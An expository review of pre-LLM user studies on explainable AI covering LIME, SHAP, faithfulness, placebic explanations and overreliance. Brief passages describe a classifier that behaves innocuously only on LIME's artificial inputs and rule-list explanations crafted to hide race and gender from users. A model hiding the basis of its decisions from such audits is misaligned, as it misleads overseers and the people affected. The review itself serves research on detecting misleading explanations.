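# Misleading explanations in user studies of machine-learning classifiers before large language models

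## How classifiers were explained and how people's trust was measured

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "high risk" or "low risk" for a defendant. Many accurate classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. From the mid-2010s, computer scientists developed methods that attach an explanation to a prediction, and the field became known as explainable AI. Researchers then ran experiments to see whether people noticed when the prediction, the explanation or the model was faulty, and often people did not. For these experiments, an explanation is misleading if it leads people to accept a prediction or a model they would reject if they knew the facts, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

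### A review, a label and the explanations people saw

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive or negative. Its developers collect a few thousand reviews already marked positive or negative, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the marks. In the simplest design, every word has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of the words present and turns the total into a probability. Neural networks combine words in ways that such a sum can't capture. As an invented example, a classifier might give the book review "Lovely cover and a great first chapter, but after that the story is dull" a 0.63 probability of being positive. It would then wrongly label the review positive, when most readers would call it negative.

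Participants in the experiments saw explanations in several forms. The most common form for text is feature highlighting, which marks the words that most influenced the prediction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) coloured the influential words of a review to match the "positive" or "negative" button on the screen. Other displays give each feature a number. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts flu, and a short chart shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

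A rule list describes the whole model, while highlights and weights usually describe one prediction. For example, a rule might classify a review as positive if it contains "great" and does not contain "refund". Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used rule lists in *How do I fool you?* to explain a model that labels defendants as risky or not risky.

Written explanations are the form closest to ordinary speech, but they were hard to generate automatically before large language models. Bansal and colleagues wanted them for questions from the American law-school entrance test and found no program that could generate reasonable ones. One of the researchers wrote them instead, condensing a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and composing arguments for the wrong ones, so the explanations had no connection to the model's computation.

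### How LIME and SHAP estimate which words mattered

Highlights and weights usually come from a post-hoc method, a separate program that analyses the prediction after the model has made it. Most of the experiments use one of two such methods.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, and it needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. The program makes many copies of the review with random words missing and runs each copy through the classifier. Suppose the score falls from 0.63 to 0.38 without "lovely", to 0.45 without "great" and to 0.20 without both, and rises to 0.85 without "dull". The program then fits a simple model *g*, which gives each word a single weight and adds the weights up. It chooses the weights that minimise

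Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the altered copies, f is the classifier, and π(z) shrinks as a copy departs further from the original review. A cap on the number of words, ten in most of the paper's tests, keeps the result readable. In this example the weights come out at +0.25 for "lovely", +0.18 for "great" and −0.22 for "dull", and a display that marks only the evidence for the predicted label would highlight the first two words.

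SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. Consider the two-word review "not good". Say the model's score is 0.5 with no words known, 0.9 with only "good", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.1 with both. If "good" comes first it adds 0.4, and "not" then takes away 0.8. If "not" comes first it takes away 0.1, and "good" then takes away another 0.3. Averaging over the two orders gives "good" a value of +0.05 and "not" a value of −0.45, which together account for the whole drop from 0.5 to 0.1. For n features the general formula is

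φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division meets three conditions at once. The contributions must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's share must not fall when a change to the model makes that feature count for more.

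The proof concerns how credit is divided among the features, but the problems mostly come from the numbers used in that calculation. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so programs test only a sample of them. Most classifiers also cannot accept an input with missing values, so the program has to fill them in. Programs usually do this as if the features varied independently, which in a table of loans can pair one applicant's income with another's monthly instalment. The model's output on such a record may have little to do with its behaviour on real people.

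LIME has similar weaknesses. Its simple model is a straight-line approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful explanation of this form where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. In the "not good" example, a single number for "good" cannot show that the word helps alone and hurts after "not". The explanation also depends on how many altered copies of the input LIME draws. Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, shows two explanations of the same input, one from 200 copies and one from 2,000, that differ. The same talk describes a more disturbing case, in which the explanations did not show that race mattered even though the classifier decided on race alone for records that looked real. It behaved innocuously only when a record looked like one of LIME's artificial copies.

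Two studies measured how accurate explanations are when nobody is trying to mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the important words were known in advance, and it recovered more than 90% of them. That is reassuring for simple classifiers, but nobody has such a list for large neural networks, which are the models people want explained. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treated explanations of positive predictions as rules and counted the cases in which the rule gave "positive" and the model did not. For LIME, the rate was 19.78% on one credit dataset, 15.71% on a second and 3.33% on a third.

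### Fidelity and faithfulness

That last test compares outputs, and a comparison of outputs can miss the thing people most want to know. Consider a model and an explanation of it:

- Model: negative if the review contains "refund".
- Explanation: negative if the review contains "broken".

An explanation might say that a classifier relies on the word "broken" when it actually ignores that word and relies on another. If the two words always appear together in the reviews, the explanation has 100% fidelity, meaning that it gives the same output as the model every time. But it isn't faithful, because it doesn't name the factor that actually produced the prediction.

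Lakkaraju and Bastani define an explanation's fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average disagreement between explanation E and model B over the data. They prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still hide features that users would object to. This is possible because features can be correlated. For example, if a defendant's race can be reconstructed from other features, a rule list can reproduce a race-based model's decisions without mentioning race.

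Terminology varies across the original papers. Ribeiro and colleagues use "locally faithful" for an explanation that behaves like the model near one input, which this report calls fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list about a dozen competing terms. They also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that human judges can assess only plausibility. Someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

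Jacovi and Goldberg's best illustration is a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because they would learn to distrust predictions with silly-looking highlights. Yet every highlight would misrepresent how the model works. So whether explanations help or harm users in a study does not prove whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

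### What explanations were supposed to do

Researchers originally hoped that explanations would expose errors. The idea was that people would stop following the model if an explanation showed that it was right for bad reasons, or showed why it was wrong. As Bansal and colleagues put it, a person should grow sceptical when the explanation "doesn't 'make sense'".

Ribeiro and colleagues had some evidence for this. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the image regions that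 LIME highlighted, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

The result is striking, but the test was small and favourable to the method. The same students answered twice with no comparison group, so a second look at the photographs may explain part of the change. The flaw was also one that anybody could recognise once the explanation highlighted the snow. Elsewhere in the same paper, an image classifier labels an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and the explanation highlights the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that such an explanation raises trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because the mistake looks reasonable. They count this in the method's favour, but the added trust could mislead someone who has to decide whether to accept that particular label.

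### Trust, reliance and overreliance

The husky experiment measured what students said about a model, but not whether they would have followed its advice. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually record by questionnaire, whereas they record reliance, which is behaviour, by checking whether a person's decision follows the model's.

Studies have often used "trust" to mean both people's attitude toward a system and their reliance on it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare an experiment on fake hotel reviews with one on university admissions. The hotel experiment defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine, and reported that explanations increased it. The admissions experiment used a survey scale and found no effect. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the experiments measured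 different things. Scharowski and colleagues also cite a 2003 study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give one reason trust and reliance can differ: people also rely on a system to save time or effort.

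Reliance is no fault in itself, since following good advice is sensible. The fault is overreliance, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define as how often people agree with a model when it is incorrect. As a fraction:

overreliance = wrong predictions that the person follows ÷ all wrong predictions shown

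Its counterpart, underreliance, is the failure to accept correct predictions. A simpler measure would be overall agreement, the share of all predictions that a person follows, but it cannot show either fault. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave participants 12 loan applications with a model that was right on eight and wrong on four. Here are three imaginary participants in that design, each of whom agrees with the model eight times out of 12:

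| Participant | Right advice followed (of 8) | Wrong advice followed (of 4) | Agreement | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 66.7% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 6 | 2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% |

Participants A and C have the same value in the agreement column, even though A catches every error and C catches none. A rise in agreement after researchers add explanations is just as ambiguous.

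A measure that takes correctness into account can still be misleading if it combines responses to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make participants better at catching errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

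A person can agree with a model without being swayed by it. Someone who misreads the book review unaided will call it positive whatever the screen shows. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as unknowable whenever a person's own first answer matches the advice. To separate agreement from influence, some experiments ask for an answer both before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses such pairs to compute a "switch fraction", the share of cases in which the person changed to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, out of all cases of initial disagreement. Where participants see the advice from the start, researchers need to compare them with a group that works alone or sees predictions without explanations.

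Good measurement is still fairly rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that met its criteria. It excluded several that recorded only measures such as accuracy, agreement or switching. This distinction matters in practice because the usual argument for pairing a person with a model is complementary performance, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. That requires the person to reject the model's wrong predictions rather than its correct ones.

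### Three ways an explanation can mislead

The experiments put people in three different situations, and the book review can illustrate each.

One kind of misleading explanation has no content. The screen shows the label "positive", followed by "because the algorithm analysed the words of the review". This is phrased as a reason but would fit any review with any label. Psychologists call such explanations placebic, by analogy with a sugar pill. They give readers nothing to check, so if readers accept the label more readily than they would without one, the mere presence of a reason must be the cause.

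In another case, the explanation accurately reflects how the classifier worked, but the prediction is wrong. LIME highlights "lovely" and "great", which did push the classifier towards "positive". This is the fairest test of the original hope that explanations would help people notice errors, since an attentive reader can see that the highlights skip everything after "but". However, a hurried reader may stop at the highlighted words, because they are good evidence for the wrong answer.

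In the last case, someone has altered or selected the explanation on purpose. Suppose the classifier relies on the reviewer's name, but its seller removes the name from the explanation and shows "great" instead. Lakkaraju and Bastani did the equivalent with a bail model that used race and gender. Under their formal definition, an explanation is misleading when people who see it judge the model's trustworthiness incorrectly. They establish the correct judgment by showing people the model itself. Careful reading offers little protection, because the manipulation has removed the feature that a careful reader would object to.

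## Explanations with no information in them

### A request at a photocopier

The word "placebic" comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which tested whether people attend to the content of a reason or only notice that one was given. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to pay for photocopies and asked to use the machine first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier, and the rest heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

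| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues explained this as a learned script. In their account, people have learned to grant a small favour that comes with a reason, and they weigh the reason only when saying yes takes some effort.

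Later writers often cited the experiment as proof that any reason will do, leaving out that the empty reason made no difference for large favours. The evidence for small favours is also weak, since it rests on a difference of five people: 9 of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 with the empty one. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), gives this difference as 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which is just enough to count as statistically significant. The contrast between small and large favours, on which the idea of a script depends, is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so it could easily be chance.

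Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at copiers. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. The other two did not reproduce the 1978 pattern, although Folkes had changed some of the conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied by maintaining that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

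### A diet app with empty reasons

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the copier design to software. Thirty people with a background in computing tried a nutrition app, ten without explanations, ten with placebic ones and ten with real ones. Each planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight, and the app recommended a salad for lunch although she disliked salad. The placebic version asked for her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the real version explained that the algorithm would use them to calculate her calorie needs.

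Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of ten in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did.

The wording of the explanations complicates this result. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that no program had made. They were more detailed than the placebic ones but no more faithful. People in the placebic group read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gave them no real reason, but it did promise a better result, and three people who turned the salad down said they were aware of that promise. The group without explanations saw only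 that the salad was the recommended meal, so some of the four salads in the placebic group may be due to the promise.

Four salads in each group of ten do not show that empty and real explanations work equally well. A result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%, so the two kinds of explanation could differ by more than 30 points in either direction. Questionnaire scores have the same problem. If two groups of ten truly differ by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, the experiment has less than one chance in five of detecting it. A null result from groups this small can make a very large gap unlikely, such as real explanations persuading nearly everyone and empty ones nearly no one. The difference between no salads and four is also weak evidence, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about 9% of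 the time. For this reason, Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive figures and described a tendency.

Larger studies have had mixed results. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people 60 images with a classifier's labels, 48 of which were correct. One group also saw placebic explanations, such as "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy". *Beyond Satisfaction*, a review by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), reports that these explanations strongly increased agreement compared with no explanation. Because most of the labels were correct, that increase alone doesn't show whether people accepted more of the wrong ones. The review also describes an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that holds generally, a result from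 a conversation at a copier may not apply to software.

### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Eiband and colleagues recommended that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise they can't tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence. Lai and Tan (2019) made such a comparison in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, with 80 people in each group.

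Lai and Tan asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had written the fakes for an earlier project. Each participant judged 20 reviews after three training examples and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Lai and Tan also trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, and it was right on 87% of reviews outside its training data. People working without the classifier's help scored 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

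Some groups saw only the classifier's label. Others also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shading for larger weights. In the random version, the program shaded ten words chosen at random. Another group saw the label and a true statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate.

| Shown with the label | Correct labels followed | Incorrect labels followed | Participants' accuracy |
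|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% |
| Real highlights | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Statement of accuracy | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% |

People scored higher with the real highlights, as the last column shows, because they deferred more often to a classifier that was usually right. The highlights led them to follow correct labels 14.3 points more often and incorrect labels 14.1 points more often, so they were no better at telling which labels to reject. If the classifier had been right only half the time, and people had followed its correct and incorrect labels at the rates in the table, they would have scored about 53% with or without the highlights.

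The random highlights show how much of the effect came from having any highlights at all. Over all labels, people agreed with the classifier 64.4% of the time when they saw only the label, 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Random highlights therefore raised agreement by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 14.3 for real ones. The difference between random and real highlights was statistically significant, and Lai and Tan took it as a sign that people got something from the weights beyond a placebo effect.

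The experiment gives weaker evidence that random highlights increased overreliance than that real ones did. Few of the labels people saw were incorrect, so each group made only about 200 judgments of them, and the rise from 60.0% to 65.9% with random highlights could be chance. The rise to 74.1% with real highlights is much less likely to be chance.

Lai and Tan warn that their task may be unusual, because the machine was far better at it than the people were. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for disputing the classifier's label, with or without highlights. Their participants were also crowd workers, who may not resemble the general public.

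### Senseless highlights that lowered confidence

Other experiments found that meaningless explanations made people think less of a model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% of the time for others. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw red boxes over features that distinguish the animals, such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes over background trees or indistinct patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and checked with 14 other people that only the boxes over distinguishing features looked sensible.

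The students then predicted, for each of 50 new, unlabeled pictures, whether the system would get it right. Those who had seen senseless boxes predicted significantly more failures than either of the other groups, although all three groups had watched equally accurate systems. When asked directly how accurate the system was, they also gave a lower percentage than the group without explanations. Sensible boxes did not raise estimates above those of the group without explanations.

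Nourani and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a mistake, because they fell short of the accuracy the students had observed. The estimates could also reflect good judgment. The students were predicting how the system would do on new pictures, and a classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them may well fail when the trees change. The students who noticed the snow in the husky experiment drew much the same conclusion, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted that as a success. The study by Nourani and colleagues had no real classifier, so nobody can say which estimate was right. As they point out, a senseless highlight may also be faithful if the model uses the background.

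The cat-and-dog experiment measured beliefs about accuracy. It could not usefully test whether people would follow the system's advice, because anyone can recognise a dog. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) partly addresses this with a task in which people answered questions about videos with the help of a system that suggested answers. People agreed with the system most often when its explanations were good, less often when it gave none, and least often when its explanations were poor. The suggested answers were equally accurate in all three groups, so poor explanations produced underreliance by leading people to reject some correct answers.

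### Offensive tweets, stated trust and observed trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both what people said and what they did in the same experiment. Participants first marked 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive on their own. They then marked 15 tweets described as "very similar", this time with a classifier's labels in view. These were actually the same tweets, which showed when the classifier had changed someone's mind. The researchers divided the number of times a person gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one by the number of chances to do so.

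The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The 3% classifier was the same as the 97% one but trained on reversed labels. Each was shown with no highlights, with four highlighted words that had driven the label, or with four highlighted words chosen at random. This made nine groups, with 286 people in total after exclusions.

With the most accurate classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust on a questionnaire, averaging 3.0 against 2.7 for people who saw either kind of highlight. Yet they were misled least often, giving up a correct answer for a wrong label in 6% of possible cases, compared with 17% for people who saw random highlights and 36% for people who saw real ones. Anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that highlights made people more cautious.

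These percentages come from very few events. A classifier that is 97% accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had around 32 members, so the three rates correspond to about two, five and eleven people. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per set, which gave people more chances to go wrong. Its rates were 11%, 13% and 12%, with no sign of an effect. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and highly variable. The experiment is a good reason to measure stated trust and behaviour separately, but it is weak evidence about the size or direction of the gap between them.

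The questionnaire results for the 76% classifier are more consistent with the cats and dogs results. Random highlights lowered its trust score from 2.6 to 2.2, while real highlights left it at 2.6. Trust in the 3% classifier was low whatever people saw, which is unsurprising because nearly all its labels were plainly wrong.

Papenmeier and colleagues also checked how much information their random highlights carried. They deleted everything except the four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. The most accurate classifier gave the same label 98% of the time with the real highlights and 74% of the time with the random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Random highlights can still be informative in short texts. The tweets averaged about 15 words, so four random words will often include one that helps predict the label.

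### Empty explanations and satisfaction

Many evaluations of explanations ask users only whether they are satisfied. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, expected almost any coherent explanation to score better on such a survey than no explanation, and tested this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised two tactics with a program that recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw an uninformative (placebic) explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

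The survey did not confirm the expectation. The three groups, 96 people in all, did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or with the program, and the slight differences favoured the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. In the abstract, they nevertheless claim to have shown that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality.

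On the test puzzles, people who had seen useful explanations did better than people who had seen empty ("placebic") ones. They scored 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that combined speed and number of moves, a significant difference. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the useful group's score. These figures leave out 163 of the 371 test attempts, because people did not finish them, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. If empty explanations changed who gave up, the exclusions could have distorted the comparison.

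As with the diet app, finding no significant difference in satisfaction does not show that the groups were equally satisfied. In their follow-up, Shymanski and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would regard as negligible and check whether the data rule out anything larger. The team recruited 189 people, 63 per group, to learn at what age imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. A placebic explanation stated that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits, and a useful one added that the person had a long lifespan and would gain from higher monthly payments.

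Within the chosen limit of half a point on a seven-point scale, people were as satisfied with the program that gave placebic explanations as with the one that gave useful ones, though the equivalence test was only just significant (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice session, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. People were again no more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none. On the final test, people chose ages that were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The surveys therefore largely missed a difference in quality that showed up in a test of learning.

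The program in these two experiments always gave the right answer, so nobody could be misled into accepting a wrong one. The experiments are still relevant to the stronger version of the copier story, in which people are grateful for any explanation. Both were designed to confirm that version, but neither found evidence for it.

### Why the results differ

People may discount a meaningless explanation when they can recognize it as meaningless. A box around a tree is obviously a poor reason to call something a dog. But few people know which words in a hotel review indicate a fake, so a random word might look like a clue. One of Lai and Tan's participants had noticed "my" and "I" in a fake training example and looked for them in other reviews. Similarly, the diet app's users knew nothing that contradicted its sentences.

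The trophy images don't fit this account if "nonsense" means a lack of information. "Because it looks like a trophy" obviously adds nothing, yet it increased agreement. Such an empty sentence gives people no reason to doubt the label, whereas a highlighted tree suggests that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image. Explanations with no content and those with visibly bad content may therefore have opposite effects, but researchers have called both "meaningless".

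Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, put more weight on the task. They argue that people who can check an answer judge a system by its performance, while people who cannot check it rely on other signs, including the explanation. In their experiment, 162 people worked on tasks that were hard to check, with a system that picked its answers at random and was wrong half the time. Plausible explanations raised both stated trust and the share of their answers that people changed to match the system's. This supports the claim about people who cannot check answers, but the experiment included no easy tasks for comparison. It also had no group with empty explanations, so it can't show whether the effect came from the plausible content or just from the presence of an explanation.

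The two accounts are difficult to tell apart because their conditions tend to occur together. People who can do the task themselves, such as recognising a dog, can also recognise a bad reason for an answer, and people who can't, as with spotting fake reviews, usually miss bad reasons too. None of these experiments varied the two conditions independently. Nor did any vary how much was at stake in a wrong decision, although the copier effect vanished when the stakes were higher. Eiband and colleagues proposed testing the effect of stakes with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. Accounts of when people check an explanation make predictions about both untested questions.

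The closest thing to a direct test used a statement about the classifier's accuracy rather than an explanation. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible labels. These participants still agreed with it 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for people who saw only the label. Another group read the same figure and was also told that the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times. This group agreed with it 66.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from people who saw only the label. The added remark contained no new information and only made it easier to see that the stated accuracy was no better than chance.

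## Wrong advice on reviews and logic questions

### Earlier studies in which the model did better alone

Lai and Tan's participants became better at spotting fake hotel reviews with the classifier's help, but every group would have scored higher by always copying the classifier's label. Bansal and colleagues noticed the same pattern in other experiments that researchers had cited as evidence that explanations help.

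| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition of food (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The hotel figure comes from people who saw a statement of the classifier's accuracy instead of highlights. With either kind of help, people with a model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

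Results like these can't show that explanations help people judge advice, because people may have just deferred more often to a model that was usually right, as with the hotel highlights. Bansal and colleagues therefore looked for complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone.

When a person and a model are about equally accurate, the person gains little accuracy by always copying the model and none by always ignoring it. To score higher than both the model and their own unaided score, they need some skill or luck in choosing when to follow it.

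Bansal and colleagues also argue that a very accurate model leaves little room for complementary performance. In the hotel experiment, the classifier's 87% accuracy left 13 points for improvement, nearly as many as the 16 in their own review tasks. The obstacle there was more that people were too poor at the task to gain those points. Bansal and colleagues concede that a weak partner can still be useful if it makes mistakes on different cases from the strong partner.

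### Three tasks with evenly matched partners

For their own experiment, the researchers recruited online workers to judge whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The model was RoBERTa, a neural network for text, which they trained further for each task. They measured how well people did unaided in pilot studies, then selected reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people were.

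| Task | Items | Model right | Model wrong | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 42 | 8 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 42 | 8 | 84% | 85% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% | 67% |

About 100 people in each task worked without the model's help. Another 100 or so saw the model's answer with a confidence score, such as 62.7%. The remaining groups, of similar size, also saw some form of explanation. The simplest form supported only the model's answer. For reviews it was a set of highlights computed by LIME, and for LSAT questions it was an argument of up to two sentences.

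Neural networks' confidence scores are often higher than their accuracy justifies, so the team used separate data to adjust the scores for reviews. This made the test harder for explanations, which had to add something to an already informative score. Unlike Lai and Tan's study, the experiment had no group that saw only the label, so it can't show whether explanations are better than a label alone.

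The pay discouraged participants from copying the model, at least on the reviews. Each correct answer earned 5 cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who always agreed with the model would have earned $2.10 for 42 correct reviews but no bonus. The LSAT scheme discouraged copying less. It paid 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, and someone who always agreed with the model, which was 65% accurate, would have earned the first two bonuses.

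Participants found out after every item whether they had been right. This gave them a chance to learn when the model failed, which people who use a classifier at work may never get. The conditions were therefore fairly favorable for learning to reject bad advice.

### Confidence scores helped, but explanations added nothing measurable

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's labels and confidence scores reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. The same held for the other tasks, where people with confidence scores did better than unaided people by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions.

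A confidence score could produce the result on beer reviews. When the researchers divided the 50 reviews at the model's median confidence, the higher-confidence half contained one wrong label and the lower-confidence half contained seven. A person who accepted all 25 higher-confidence labels and judged the other 25 reviews without help, at the unaided average of 82%, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%. This calculation assumes that the lower-confidence reviews are no harder for people than the rest. Few participants described so strict a rule, but of the 409 whose written comments the team analysed, 90 mentioned using the confidence score, and 24 of these named a cut-off, such as 85%.

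Adding explanations for the model's answer did not significantly raise accuracy in any task. On beer reviews, people scored 88% with explanations and 89% without (p = 0.24). The p-values were 0.22 for book reviews and 0.64 for LSAT questions.

A null result can mean that an experiment was too small, as with the diet app study, which had groups of ten. The beer result is much more informative. Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect of adding highlights is roughly between a loss of 2.5 percentage points and a gain of half a point, so a large benefit is very unlikely. The LSAT comparison is less precise. With only 20 questions, luck moves one person's score by around ten percentage points, and even with 100 people in each group, the study could easily miss a true difference of two points.

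People found the model's help more useful with some explanations, but their accuracy did not improve to match. The best-liked explanations on the reviews were phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these phrases called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. The team had not planned this comparison and ran no significance tests on it.

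Raymond Fok, a member of the team, later collected such experiments in a table in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), written with Daniel Weld. Of the 29 entries, 21 failed to reach complementary performance. The entries for the reviews and the LSAT both have an asterisk, because people reached complementary performance with confidence scores alone, so the result can't be credited to the explanations.

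### Gains on right answers and losses on wrong ones

An average effect near zero can hide two opposite effects of explanations on people's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues analyzed the items the model got right separately from those it got wrong. Explanations for the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions, meaning more people accepted the model's mistake.

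Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 points on items the model gets right and lowers it by 10 points on items it gets wrong. If a is the model's accuracy, the net change is

2a − 10(1 − a)

| Model's accuracy | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +1.90 | −0.50 | +1.40 |
| 84% | +1.68 | −1.60 | +0.08 |
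| 65% | +1.30 | −3.50 | −2.20 |

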